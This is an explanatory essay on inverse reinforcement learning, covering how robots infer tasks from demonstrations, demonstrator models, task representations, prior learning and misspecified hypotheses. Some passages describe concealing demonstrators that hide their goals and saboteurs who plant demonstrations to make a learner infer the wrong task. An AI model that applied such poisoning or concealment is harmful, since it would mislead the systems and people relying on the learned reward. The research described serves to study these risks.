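# Inferring a task from a few demonstrations when the demonstrator may not be cooperative

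## What a robot infers from a demonstration, and what it assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A system watches a person or another machine carry out a task and looks for a *reward function* that would explain the behaviour. A reward function gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error a way of behaving that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to the literature review *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) put it in mathematical form and offered three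 algorithms for it.

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is attractive because most reward functions are hard to write by hand. Chess is an exception, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade off the things a driver cares about. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and related work in economics, repeat an older complaint that reinforcement learning offers no way to choose a reward that would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can do these things without being able to state the trade-offs, so the idea is to let the robot watch them.

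A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and actions produced by a *demonstrator*. The *learner* is the robot or program that uses the demonstration to infer the demonstrator's *intent*, the task it was actually pursuing. To do this, the learner needs a *demonstrator model*, which is an assumption about why the demonstrator acted as it did.

The question comes up in homes and factories, where a person shows a robot arm how to make tea or sort parts, and on a much larger scale on the road. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Developers of self-driving cars also use inferred rewards to predict trajectories and guide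 the car. Most of the Google Maps travellers had no reason to care what a computer would infer from their routes, but an intruder whom a security patrol is tracking does care, and so does a poacher who expects rangers to study his movements.

### States, actions and rewards

IRL needs a description of the world in which the demonstrator acts, usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates its parts. A robot has to cross a courtyard. It knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass.

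The *states* are the places where a walker can be, and the *actions* are the steps available from each place. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. On dry ground a step north takes the walker north, but on ice it may do so only nine times in ten. The *reward* is a score for what happens. Reaching the far gate might earn 10 points, stepping on pavement 0, and stepping on grass either 0 or −2, depending on the rule. Milli and Dragan use the same values for the goal, the safe tiles and the dangerous tiles in a grid experiment. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state.

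"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters. If people avoid the lawn after rain, the state has to include whether the lawn is wet, or the learner will attribute their detours to something else.

To judge an action one has to look past its immediate reward to everything that can follow. The usual measure is the *action value* $Q^*_R(s,a)$, the total that a demonstrator with reward function $R$ can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards:

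$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*_R(s',a')$$

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The sum adds up the value of the best continuation from each state $s'$ the action might lead to, weighted by that state's probability. With no discounting, setting out along the pavement is worth 10, and setting out across a single patch of forbidden grass is worth 8. If the grass is open to everyone, both are worth 10.

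In ordinary reinforcement learning, all of this, including the reward, defines the problem, and the unknown is the policy. In IRL, the learner has the states, the actions, the transitions and some demonstrations, and the unknown is $R$. This setup also assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions match the real ones, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Someone who wrongly thinks the lawn ends in a locked fence will walk round the lawn, and a learner that overlooks the mistake will conclude that they dislike grass.

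### Why not just copy the actions?

A learner can copy a demonstrator without inferring a reward. The simplest form of *imitation learning*, *behavioural cloning*, trains a model on pairs of situations and actions to produce the action from the situation, much as one would train it to label photographs. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert behaves that way.

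The two approaches differ once something in the courtyard changes. Suppose the robot has watched people go round by the pavement, and then a delivery van blocks the pavement. A copying robot has no example of this situation and must rely on its model's extrapolation. A robot with a reward function can plan a new route. If there is no penalty for crossing the grass, it crosses. If the penalty is 2 and reaching the gate is worth 10, it still crosses, for a total of 8. Designers who find that unacceptable can identify the −2 as too small a penalty for the damage.

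Ng and Russell wrote, in a passage quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Economists reached a similar position independently. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so there is no record of how Danes buy cars under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the high tax and then calculated what the same people would do under other rates, which they could not have done by copying past purchases.

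But copying needs no theory of the person. It learns what people do in each situation without assuming that they do it well or for any particular reason. Reward inference also takes a lot of computation, since the learner has to solve the MDP repeatedly to see what behaviour each candidate reward would produce. Based on the evidence below, I think its bigger problem is that it relies on a model of the demonstrator. A copying robot that has misunderstood its demonstrator at least does something that somebody once did in a similar situation, whereas a robot with the wrong reward function will pursue it competently in situations where nobody has demonstrated anything.

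### Noisy choices and Bayes' rule

People don't always take the best action. If the learner assumed that they did, a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. The standard repair is the *noisy-rational* model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^*_R(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^*_R(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

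The *temperature* τ sets how careless the demonstrator is. Take the walker for whom pavement is worth 10 and forbidden grass 8. At a temperature of 1 the formula puts them on the pavement 88% of the time. At 10 it is 55%, barely better than a coin toss, and at 0.25 they stray about three times in ten thousand. When the two routes are worth the same, the split is half and half at every temperature. (Notation varies. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, multiply by a parameter β where this formula divides by τ, so a large β means a careful demonstrator. Anyone reusing code should check which convention it follows.)

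Roboticists usually treat the noise as error. Economists use a formula of the same form, but Rawat and Rust explain that in economics the person may be choosing perfectly, based on things the observer can't see. For example, if a walker takes the pavement to avoid a wasp, the choice looks random in camera footage that doesn't show the wasp.

With a probability for each action, the learner can turn the inference around. It starts with a *prior*, the probability $P(R)$ it gives each candidate reward function before seeing anything. For a demonstration $d$ made up of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, its probabilities afterwards:

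$$P(R \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(d \mid R')\,P(R')}, \qquad P(d \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Each candidate reward function becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted what the demonstrator did. The product on the right assumes that every choice depends only on the current state and that the demonstrator sticks to one policy throughout. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same for every candidate. You can calculate the posterior by hand for two candidates, but not for very many. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, drew samples from the posterior instead of calculating it in full. A spread of probabilities also reflects the uncertainty better than a single answer does, since many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

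The model can cover more kinds of error than a single temperature can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) allows for demonstrators who act erratically and have a biased version of the reward. But this still describes people who are trying to do the task and partly failing, and it has no term for who is watching.

### Five kinds of demonstrator

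For the purpose of inference, what separates demonstrators is what they want the learner to believe.

A **literal** demonstrator does not try to influence what the robot infers. It does the task, well or badly, as it would if no one were watching, and the noisy-rational formula models this behavior. The assumption suits a learner that only observes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the assumption fails. A car and a pedestrian with different destinations meet at an intersection, and what the car does changes what the pedestrian does.

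A **pedagogic** demonstrator wants the learner to reach the truth quickly. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone in the kitchen works efficiently and avoids contaminating other food, but when a novice is watching, the cook also makes a point of letting them see the handwashing. The display gives the novice information that the efficient version leaves out. Experiments with human teachers have found the same tendency.

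A **self-interested** demonstrator wants the learner to believe whatever will make it most useful to the demonstrator, true or not. Fickinger and colleagues study robots that serve several people at once, where people can be tempted to mislead without any malice. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system that learns from how each of them sets the dial, then takes the average. One likes 19 degrees and sets 19. The other likes 23 and sets 27, which brings the average to 23. The second flatmate has to sit in the heat while demonstrating, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far such drawbacks reduce the incentive to mislead.

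A **concealing** demonstrator tries to achieve its own goal while revealing as little as possible to the learner. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) studies how to design an agent that does this under observation. Its method builds an "anti-reward", a reward function whose optimal behaviour is as different as possible from the agent's own, and uses it to steer the agent away from trajectories that would reveal its true reward function.

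A **saboteur** aims to make the learner infer the wrong task, and does so by adding *planted demonstrations* to the data. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) models an adversary who supplies a fraction of the demonstrations and shifts both the inferred reward and the behaviour of the robot trained on it. A planted demonstration can be more misleading than a concealer's route because it doesn't have to reach a real goal.

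### One person keeps to the pavement

In the courtyard example, the two routes to the gate are equally good apart from any rule about the grass. The robot starts with a probability of one half that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees one person take the pavement to the gate.

If grass is forbidden, assume that any of these people would have kept to the pavement. Everything then turns on what they would have done if it were allowed. A literal person is indifferent between the routes and takes the grass half the time. Bayes' rule gives

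$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + 1 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

A person trying to teach the robot the rule would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, so the robot can infer from seeing them on the pavement that it isn't. A person trying to hide the rule stays on the pavement whether or not the grass is allowed, so the robot learns nothing from watching them.

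| Assumed demonstrator | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Chance of pavement if grass is forbidden | P(allowed) after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Concealing | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first two demonstrators come from Milli and Dragan's paper, and the fractions follow from its set-up. The concealer row is an additional calculation that uses the same rule but does not appear in the paper.

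The same recording therefore supports three different conclusions, and we can't tell from the recording which is right, because the same person takes the same walk in every row. The demonstrator's motive affects the conclusion only through the two middle columns. For example, a resident who likes an untrodden lawn might keep to the pavement hoping that the robot will do the same. Their purpose is quite different from the concealer's, but the robot still ends up at one half.

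The exact figures depend on idealized assumptions. If the literal person is careless, with a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 2 for walking on forbidden grass, they keep to the pavement only 88% of the time when they should, and the probability that grass is allowed rises from 0.33 to 0.36. The zero for the pedagogic person is more sensitive because it assumes that a teacher always uses allowed grass. If the teacher does so only three times in four, the probability is 1/5. Milli and Dragan point out the errors that come from assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher draws too strong a conclusion, and the reverse mistake leads to one that is too weak. A robot that can't tell which it is watching may also divide its probability among several kinds of demonstrator, though it then needs grounds for the division.

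The differences are large enough to change what the robot does. Suppose that on another day the grass offers a shortcut, and that walking on it still carries a 2-point penalty if the rule forbids it. The expected penalty for crossing is 2 points for the robot that assumed a teacher, about 1.33 for the one that assumed a literal walker, and 1 for the one that assumed a concealer. If the shortcut saves 1.5 points' worth of time, the second and third robots cross the lawn and the first goes around. If it saves 1.2, only the third crosses.

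## Choosing which tasks the robot can infer

The courtyard robot had only two candidate tasks, grass allowed and grass forbidden. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse has many more. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how many candidates there are and how its prior spreads probability over them.

Suppose that all $N$ candidate tasks are equally likely and that each demonstration rules out half of those remaining. Identifying the task then takes $\log_2 N$ demonstrations, which is 3 for eight candidates and 10 for 1,024. Each extra demonstration lets the designer double the list, but the list also doubles with each independent yes-or-no question about the task, such as whether the robot may cross the grass or must shut the gate behind it. Ten such questions give 1,024 candidates, and thirty give over a billion.

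An informative prior can make up for a long list. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true task, and suppose that each demonstration halves the combined weight of its rivals without ruling any of them out. After $k$ demonstrations, the true task is more probable than all its rivals together if

$$2^k > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 1,024 equally likely candidates, that again takes 10 demonstrations. If the prior gives the true task a probability of 1/4, 2 are enough, however many other tasks share the remaining 3/4. If the prior gives it a probability of one in a million, it takes 20, and if the prior gives it zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

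Real demonstrations don't halve the list of possible tasks so neatly. A second walk along the same pavement may add little information, and checking whether a set of demonstrations is enough is a separate problem. But the count illustrates the tradeoff in making the list longer.

### Five ways to write down a task

The designer decides which tasks the robot can infer mostly by choosing a form for writing them. Here are five common forms, each with an example task from the courtyard.

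| Form | Example | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | −2 for each patch of grass, 10 for the gate | Anything that depends on an unlisted feature or on earlier events |
| Goal state | Be at the far gate | How to get there |
| Temporal-logic specification | Sign in at the lodge before reaching the gate, and never step on grass | Degrees of preference |
| Reward machine | 10 for reaching the gate after signing in, otherwise 0 | Events missing from its alphabet; counting without a limit |
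| Program | If a van is in the yard, use the gate farthest from it, otherwise the nearest gate | Very little, so the search is the hard part |

*Weighted features* are the traditional choice. The reward is a sum $R(s,a) = \sum_k \theta_k f_k(s,a)$, where the engineer supplies the features $f_k$ and the learner finds the weights $\theta_k$. This representation is compact and carries over to any layout with the same features. But if the engineer leaves out an essential feature, the learner can't recover it from any demonstration. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let a neural network find the features instead, which removes that limit but leaves many more reward functions to choose from.

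Learned reward weights can also fail on a map that has hardly changed. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe an agent on a grid that has to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. They learned a reward over tile features from demonstrations. On the original map, an agent maximising that reward with a discount factor of 0.69 avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava. The reward did not forbid lava, and at that discount three extra steps cut the value of a later reward to about a third, so a long safe detour can easily score lower than a short dangerous route.

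A *goal state* avoids this kind of trade-off because a planner can work out a new route on every map. But two people can reach the same goal state in different ways, and the difference can matter. In their literature survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a robot can put an object in exactly the right place and still break a requirement to hold it by the handle.

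A *temporal-logic specification* divides whole trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In the main experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot already knows that it must recharge and avoid lava, and a person wants to teach it one more rule, which is not to recharge while wet. With blue for water and brown for a tile that dries the robot, the rule is

$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\;\,S\;\,\text{brown})\big)$$

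$H$ means "at every step so far", $P$ means "at some step so far", and $S$ means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is on a recharging tile and has ever been in water, it must have stayed out of the water since it last dried off.

A small grammar over the four tile colours generated 930 candidate rules, and five demonstrations were enough to pick out this rule. It would have taken ten if each demonstration had only halved the list, but a demonstration is a whole trajectory of choices and can narrow the list much further. The method compares how often the demonstrator satisfies a rule with how often random actions would. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy a quarter of the time, the rule gains a factor of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ over an empty rule that permits everything.

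The same scoring favours the narrowest rule that fits, which would be a bare list of the five trajectories. The demonstrations can't exclude this rule, but it can't be written in the grammar. So a large part of the success comes from the hand-built list of candidates, which included the right answer from the start.

Specifications are easy to combine. A robot that has to satisfy both "avoid lava" and "don't recharge wet" either does both or fails, whereas the sum of two reward functions can produce very different behaviour depending on their scales. But specifications don't express how much one thing matters relative to another. A plain rule about the lawn can't allow a shortcut that saves 1.5 points' worth of time and forbid one that saves 1.2.

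A *reward machine* still uses numeric rewards but adds a memory. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines it as a set of machine states, an alphabet of events, a rule for moving between the states when events happen, and a reward for each move. One state is the start, one means success and one means failure. For a visitor who has to sign in at the lodge before reaching the gate, the machine starts in "not signed in" and moves to "signed in" when the visitor passes the lodge. Reaching the gate after signing in moves the machine to success and gives a reward of 10, while reaching it without signing in moves the machine to failure and gives no reward.

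A learner that tracks only the visitor's position can't tell those two arrivals apart. If it also tracks the machine's state, the reward again depends only on the present, and ordinary reinforcement learning works. A courtyard of 100 squares then has at most 400 combined states, while storing the full history makes the number of states grow exponentially.

Writing a reward machine by hand can be difficult. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) works out which trajectories suffice to recover one when the learner sees no rewards, event labels or machine states, and demonstrates this in grid worlds. Memarian and colleagues' system learns a similar structure by proposing sequences of subgoals for the demonstrator to try, and the environment returns success or failure. On navigation tasks with long, ordered sequences and repeated subgoals,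 the robot finished at least nine times as often as with two methods that did not learn the structure. Their system needs a demonstrator who will try the proposed sequences, so it would not work with an uncooperative one such as a poacher.

### Learning a prior from related tasks

If there are too many candidate tasks to list, the designer can try to learn which ones are likely. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) presents an early method for this, called MandRIL. It uses demonstrations of many related tasks to search for an initial reward network that can be quickly adapted to a new task from a few demonstrations.

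Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a past task and set aside some of its demonstrations for a test.
2. From the rest, compute how often the demonstrator visited each state, and compare this with how often someone pursuing the current reward would visit it. Raise the reward where the demonstrator went more often than predicted, and lower it where they went less often.
3. Check how probable the adjusted reward makes the demonstrations set aside in step 1.
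4. Change the *initial* network so that the adjustment in step 2 would have done better on that check.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the initial parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for how badly a reward predicts demonstrations of task $i$, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}_i\!\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{train}}_i(\theta)\right)$$

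For a new task, the learner starts at $\theta$ and repeats the adjustment on the new demonstrations. Performance kept improving for up to 20 adjustments.

The starting point, $\theta$, acts as a prior because a few small adjustments can't take the network far, so the learner needs more evidence to reach reward functions further from $\theta$. For a simple linear model, this is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$. It is only loosely analogous to one for a deep network, where the learner ends up with a single reward function instead of a posterior.

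The main test used simulated houses, where the robot had to go to an object or carry it to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, it saw five demonstrations of each new one. On carrying tasks in familiar houses, MandRIL succeeded 52.3% of the time, against 42.4% for a reward network trained from scratch on the same five demonstrations. On navigation tasks, the rates were 90.7% and 87.9%. The published overall rates are 77.3% and 65.4%, but the first looks too high. The mix of tasks implied by every other row of the results would put it near 72%. MandRIL would still be better, but by about half the published margin.

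Training one reward network on all the earlier tasks and then fine-tuning it gave a total of 60.8%, which was worse than starting from scratch. So experience with related tasks helped only when the network was trained to adapt quickly. In another simulated world, learning from scratch caught up once it had 20 demonstrations, so the prior mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

All of this assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That seems reasonable for a household robot learning another chore from its owner, but much less so for a security robot that learned its prior from residents and is now watching a burglar.

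### Proposing explanations and scoring them with a planner

Programs can express almost any task, so a learner can't enumerate them all, and many will fit any one demonstration. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to suggest programs. The model has general knowledge of what people tend to want.

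The system first reconstructs the demonstration as a 3D scene, with objects and relations such as "the mug is on the coaster". The vision-language model then writes a pool of short Python programs, each a guess at the demonstrator's intent. Running a program on a scene gives a planner the conditions to achieve, their order, and the constraints to respect along the way. A program for "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" finds whatever utensils are on the table, so it still works when the spatula is gone and there are three spoons.

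The planner then scores each program. It rejects any program whose assignment the demonstration violates. For each of the others, it generates different ways of completing the assignment and checks whether the demonstrated way is sensible compared with them. A detour counts as evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that goal. The calculation applies the noisy-rational model's exponential form once to the choice of plan and once to the motion, with a separate temperature for each.

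The score is also higher for more specific explanations. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" fit this demonstration. The planner samples efficient ways of doing the first. If only one in fifty of these happens to keep the mug upright, then seeing it upright favours the stricter explanation by a factor of fifty.

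The vision-language model receives the scores with notes on what failed, revises the weak programs, and adds new ones. The cycle then repeats. Finally, the robot runs the highest-scoring program in the new scene and plans its own movements from there.

Zandonati and colleagues tested this on 35 two-dimensional tasks in which an agent slides objects around a table. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, and 10 added conditions or counting, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. In the baseline, the same vision-language model received the same scene description but refined its own programs without a planner score. Success meant doing the intended task in a scene the learner had not seen.

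| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 1 demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, 3 demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting, 3 demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped the full method far more than the baseline, as expected if the scoring makes better use of evidence. The gap in the last row is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors.

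The real robot arm was tested on four longer tasks, with demonstrations of two to four minutes each. The full method found the correct program for three of them, from either one or three demonstrations, and the stripped-down versions found none. In new scenes, the full method's planned behaviour was correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner scores, the three-demonstration figure fell to 10%. The paper's headline gain of 28 points with three demonstrations must therefore be over a stronger baseline that scored around 29%. These figures exclude dropped objects and missed grasps. With only four tasks, each one changes the rate of correct programs by 25 points.

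The vision-language model serves as the prior here, so a program it never generates has zero probability in practice. The learner can't correct this prior from data. The planner is also fixed and limited to picking, moving and placing, so no program can express a task that involves pouring. The scoring assumes a literal demonstrator. If someone took a detour to mislead the robot, it would count as evidence for an intermediate goal, just as an honest detour would.

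### Do robot foundation models infer the task?

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many purposes. Several can now learn a new robot task from one demonstration without retraining. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives a basic test of whether such a model uses the demonstration at all, which is to change only the demonstration and see whether the behaviour changes in the right way.

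In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran this test in simulation. Their system, TabAct, uses a model that was trained to fill in missing values in tables of numbers and had never been trained on robot data. Each moment of the demonstration becomes a table row containing the camera images, the arm's position and the next eight actions. While the robot works, its current view becomes a new row, and the model fills in the actions.

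In the test, the robot always started from the same 20 scenes, and the demonstration showed it opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet or putting a bowl on a plate. The first column of results below comes from a wider set of new tasks, and the other two come from this test.

| Method | Success on new tasks, one demonstration | Did the task shown | Did a training task instead, out of 180 runs |
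|---|---|---|---|
| TabAct | 62.7% | 75.6% | 0 |
| Copying the action from the most similar moment | 41.8% | 48.3% | 0 |
| ContextFlow (trained on robot data) | 27.2% | 4.4% | 87 |
| ICRT (trained on robot data) | 23.3% | 0.6% | 27 |
| ICLR (trained on robot data) | 23.9% | 0.0% | 5 |

Two large pretrained robot policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, reached about 41% on the new tasks after fine-tuning on the single demonstration. With five demonstrations, TabAct rose to 81.3%.

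TabAct clearly responds to the demonstration and matches behaviour very well, but this evidence doesn't show that it infers intent. It contains no goal or reward, only a mapping from camera images to arm movements. Copying the most similar moment also passes the test nearly half the time, so a method can pass without understanding the task. To test whether TabAct infers intent, one would have to change the scene so that the demonstrated movements no longer achieve the demonstrated purpose, as removing the recharging tile did in the lava example.

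The three models trained on robot data succeed 86 to 90% of the time on tasks from their training, but when someone shows them a new task in the same scene, they often carry out one from their training instead. ContextFlow did this in almost half of its runs, even though it also received a written instruction for the new task.

RoboScript, presented in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to inferring a task. It uses a language model to turn one demonstration into notes on the roles of the objects, the order of the steps and how to grasp things, in terms such as approaching a handle from the left. A filter rejects any coordinates, so the notes can't simply record the original movements. RoboScript completed 83.4% of attempts across 50 simulated tasks, compared with 61.7% for the best conventional policy, which had 50 demonstrations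 per task.

But the notes also draw on practice in a simulator. The model rehearses each task there, and when it fails, it receives a diagnosis based on the full state of the simulated scene. A simulator can detect failure only if somebody has already programmed what counts as success, so the learner gets information about the intended task from the simulator as well as from the demonstration. This is fine for teaching a robot a known task, but it won't help to find out what an unknown person wants. According to Fang and colleagues, earlier work found that GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, did no better when its prompt included a demonstration from a different layout.

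Learning from a single video is still mostly a goal in factories. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on industrial deployment, describes it as something its developers are working toward.

### When the true task is missing from the list

All these methods choose the best explanation among those they can represent, and they can go badly wrong when the truth isn't one of them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu and Bajcsy, 2018) gives a simple example. A robot arm is working near a person, and she pushes it away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table. Her push also happens to change that distance, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

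More demonstrations can make this worse. Suppose a woman crosses the courtyard by the pavement every morning because she prefers the shade of its trees. The robot considers only two possibilities, that grass is allowed or that it is forbidden. It assumes she is the careless literal walker from the earlier example, who keeps to the pavement 88% of the time if grass is forbidden and half the time if it is allowed. After ten mornings, the robot is 99.7% sure that grass is forbidden.

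In the afternoons, the shade moves to the lawn and she walks there instead. After ten afternoons, the robot has reversed its earlier conclusion and is more than 99.9% sure that grass is allowed and that she has no preference between the routes. It was confident both times but has learned nothing about shade, so if it has to guide her across the courtyard, it may well take her through the sun.

The confidence comes from Bayes' rule, which only compares the candidate tasks with one another, so one of them will come out ahead even if all of them are poor. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that even methods that carefully track their uncertainty estimate only which candidate is right, not whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot also measure how well its candidates explain what the person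 did, and learn less when they explain it badly.

With the arm, this can work from a single push. Someone who wanted the arm nearer the table would push it straight down, and a push in another direction is an inefficient way to achieve any of the objectives on the robot's list. In Bobu and Bajcsy's method, the robot treats such a push as largely irrelevant to those objectives, so it changes its behaviour only a little.

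The courtyard robot would have a harder time, because a check of this kind would find nothing wrong during the first ten mornings, when "grass is forbidden" predicts the woman's route very well. The problem appears only in the afternoons, when the best remaining candidate predicts her choices no better than a coin toss, even though she always follows the shade.

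## Judging whether a few demonstrations are enough

A robot can have a complete list of candidate tasks and the right demonstrator model, and still have seen too few demonstrations to act on. Suppose the courtyard robot knows that people should keep off the grass but has to learn how much this matters. The penalty for crossing is either 2 or 6 points, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. The people it watches are literal demonstrators with a temperature of 1, choosing between two equally long routes.

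A walker takes the pavement 88% of the time if the penalty is 2 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6. So each walk on the pavement favours the larger penalty by a factor of only 1.13. After ten such walks, the robot gives the larger penalty a probability of 78%.

Whether this is enough depends on what the robot has to do next. If it will only choose between equally long routes, it should take the pavement whichever penalty is right, and it can stop watching. But if crossing the grass sometimes saves time worth 4 points, the robot should cross if the penalty is 2 and go round if it is 6, and a mistake either way loses 2 points.

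### Maximum-entropy IRL: matching the averages

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by its feature totals, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They look for feature weights under which a traveller would collect, on average, the same totals as the demonstrators. Many patterns of behaviour produce the same averages, so they choose the one that spreads probability over routes as evenly as the averages permit. Entropy is a measure of that spread. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a route $\zeta$ is

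$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the route's feature totals, $\theta$ is the weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the weights takes four steps:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrated routes.
2. Using the current weights, work backwards from the destination and add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state. This gives the probability of each action.
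3. Work forwards from the start to find how often a traveller would visit each state, and from that the average totals the current weights predict.
4. Raise the weight of any feature the demonstrators collected more of than predicted, lower the weight of any they collected less of, and go back to step 2 until the totals match.

Abbeel and Ng proved in 2004 that a learner whose feature expectations match the demonstrators' earns as much reward as they do, whatever the true weights on those features are. The learner can therefore do well without getting the weights right.

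But the guarantee applies to the demonstrators' true averages, which a few demonstrations may estimate badly. If the robot sees five walks, all on the pavement, the average amount of grass is zero, and only an infinite penalty on grass matches that. A walker with a penalty of 2 would produce the same record 53% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues use a fitting procedure that tends to keep the weights near zero, which reduces this problem. The robot still gets only a single set of weights, with no indication of how far off they might be.

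The model also treats noise differently from the noisy-rational formula, which divides probability among actions one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step formula splits probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. If travellers actually used all three equally, a learner using the step-by-step formula would wrongly conclude that they disliked the separate route.

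Their main test had plenty of data. Twenty-five Pittsburgh taxi drivers supplied over 100,000 miles of GPS records, and the weights of 22 features were fitted to about 1,850 trips. When the model was given the start and end of other trips, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

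### Bayesian IRL: sampling the rewards that fit

Bayesian IRL keeps a whole posterior over reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) describes a four-state world where the same behaviour has at least three reasonable explanations, each with the high reward in a different state.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores the possible reward functions by a random walk:

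1. Pick a reward function at random and solve for the best behaviour under it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward.
3. Check whether the old behaviour is still the best. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes little work because the change was small.
4. Compare how probable the old and new reward functions are, given the prior and the demonstrations. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is half as probable, move to it half the time, and so on.
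5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

After enough steps, the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability, so the record is a sample from the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a robot minimises its expected loss by planning for the average of the sampled reward functions. After ten walks on the pavement, the average penalty is 5.1 points, so the robot should take a shortcut that saves 5.5. If it used only the more probable penalty of 6, it would reject the shortcut.

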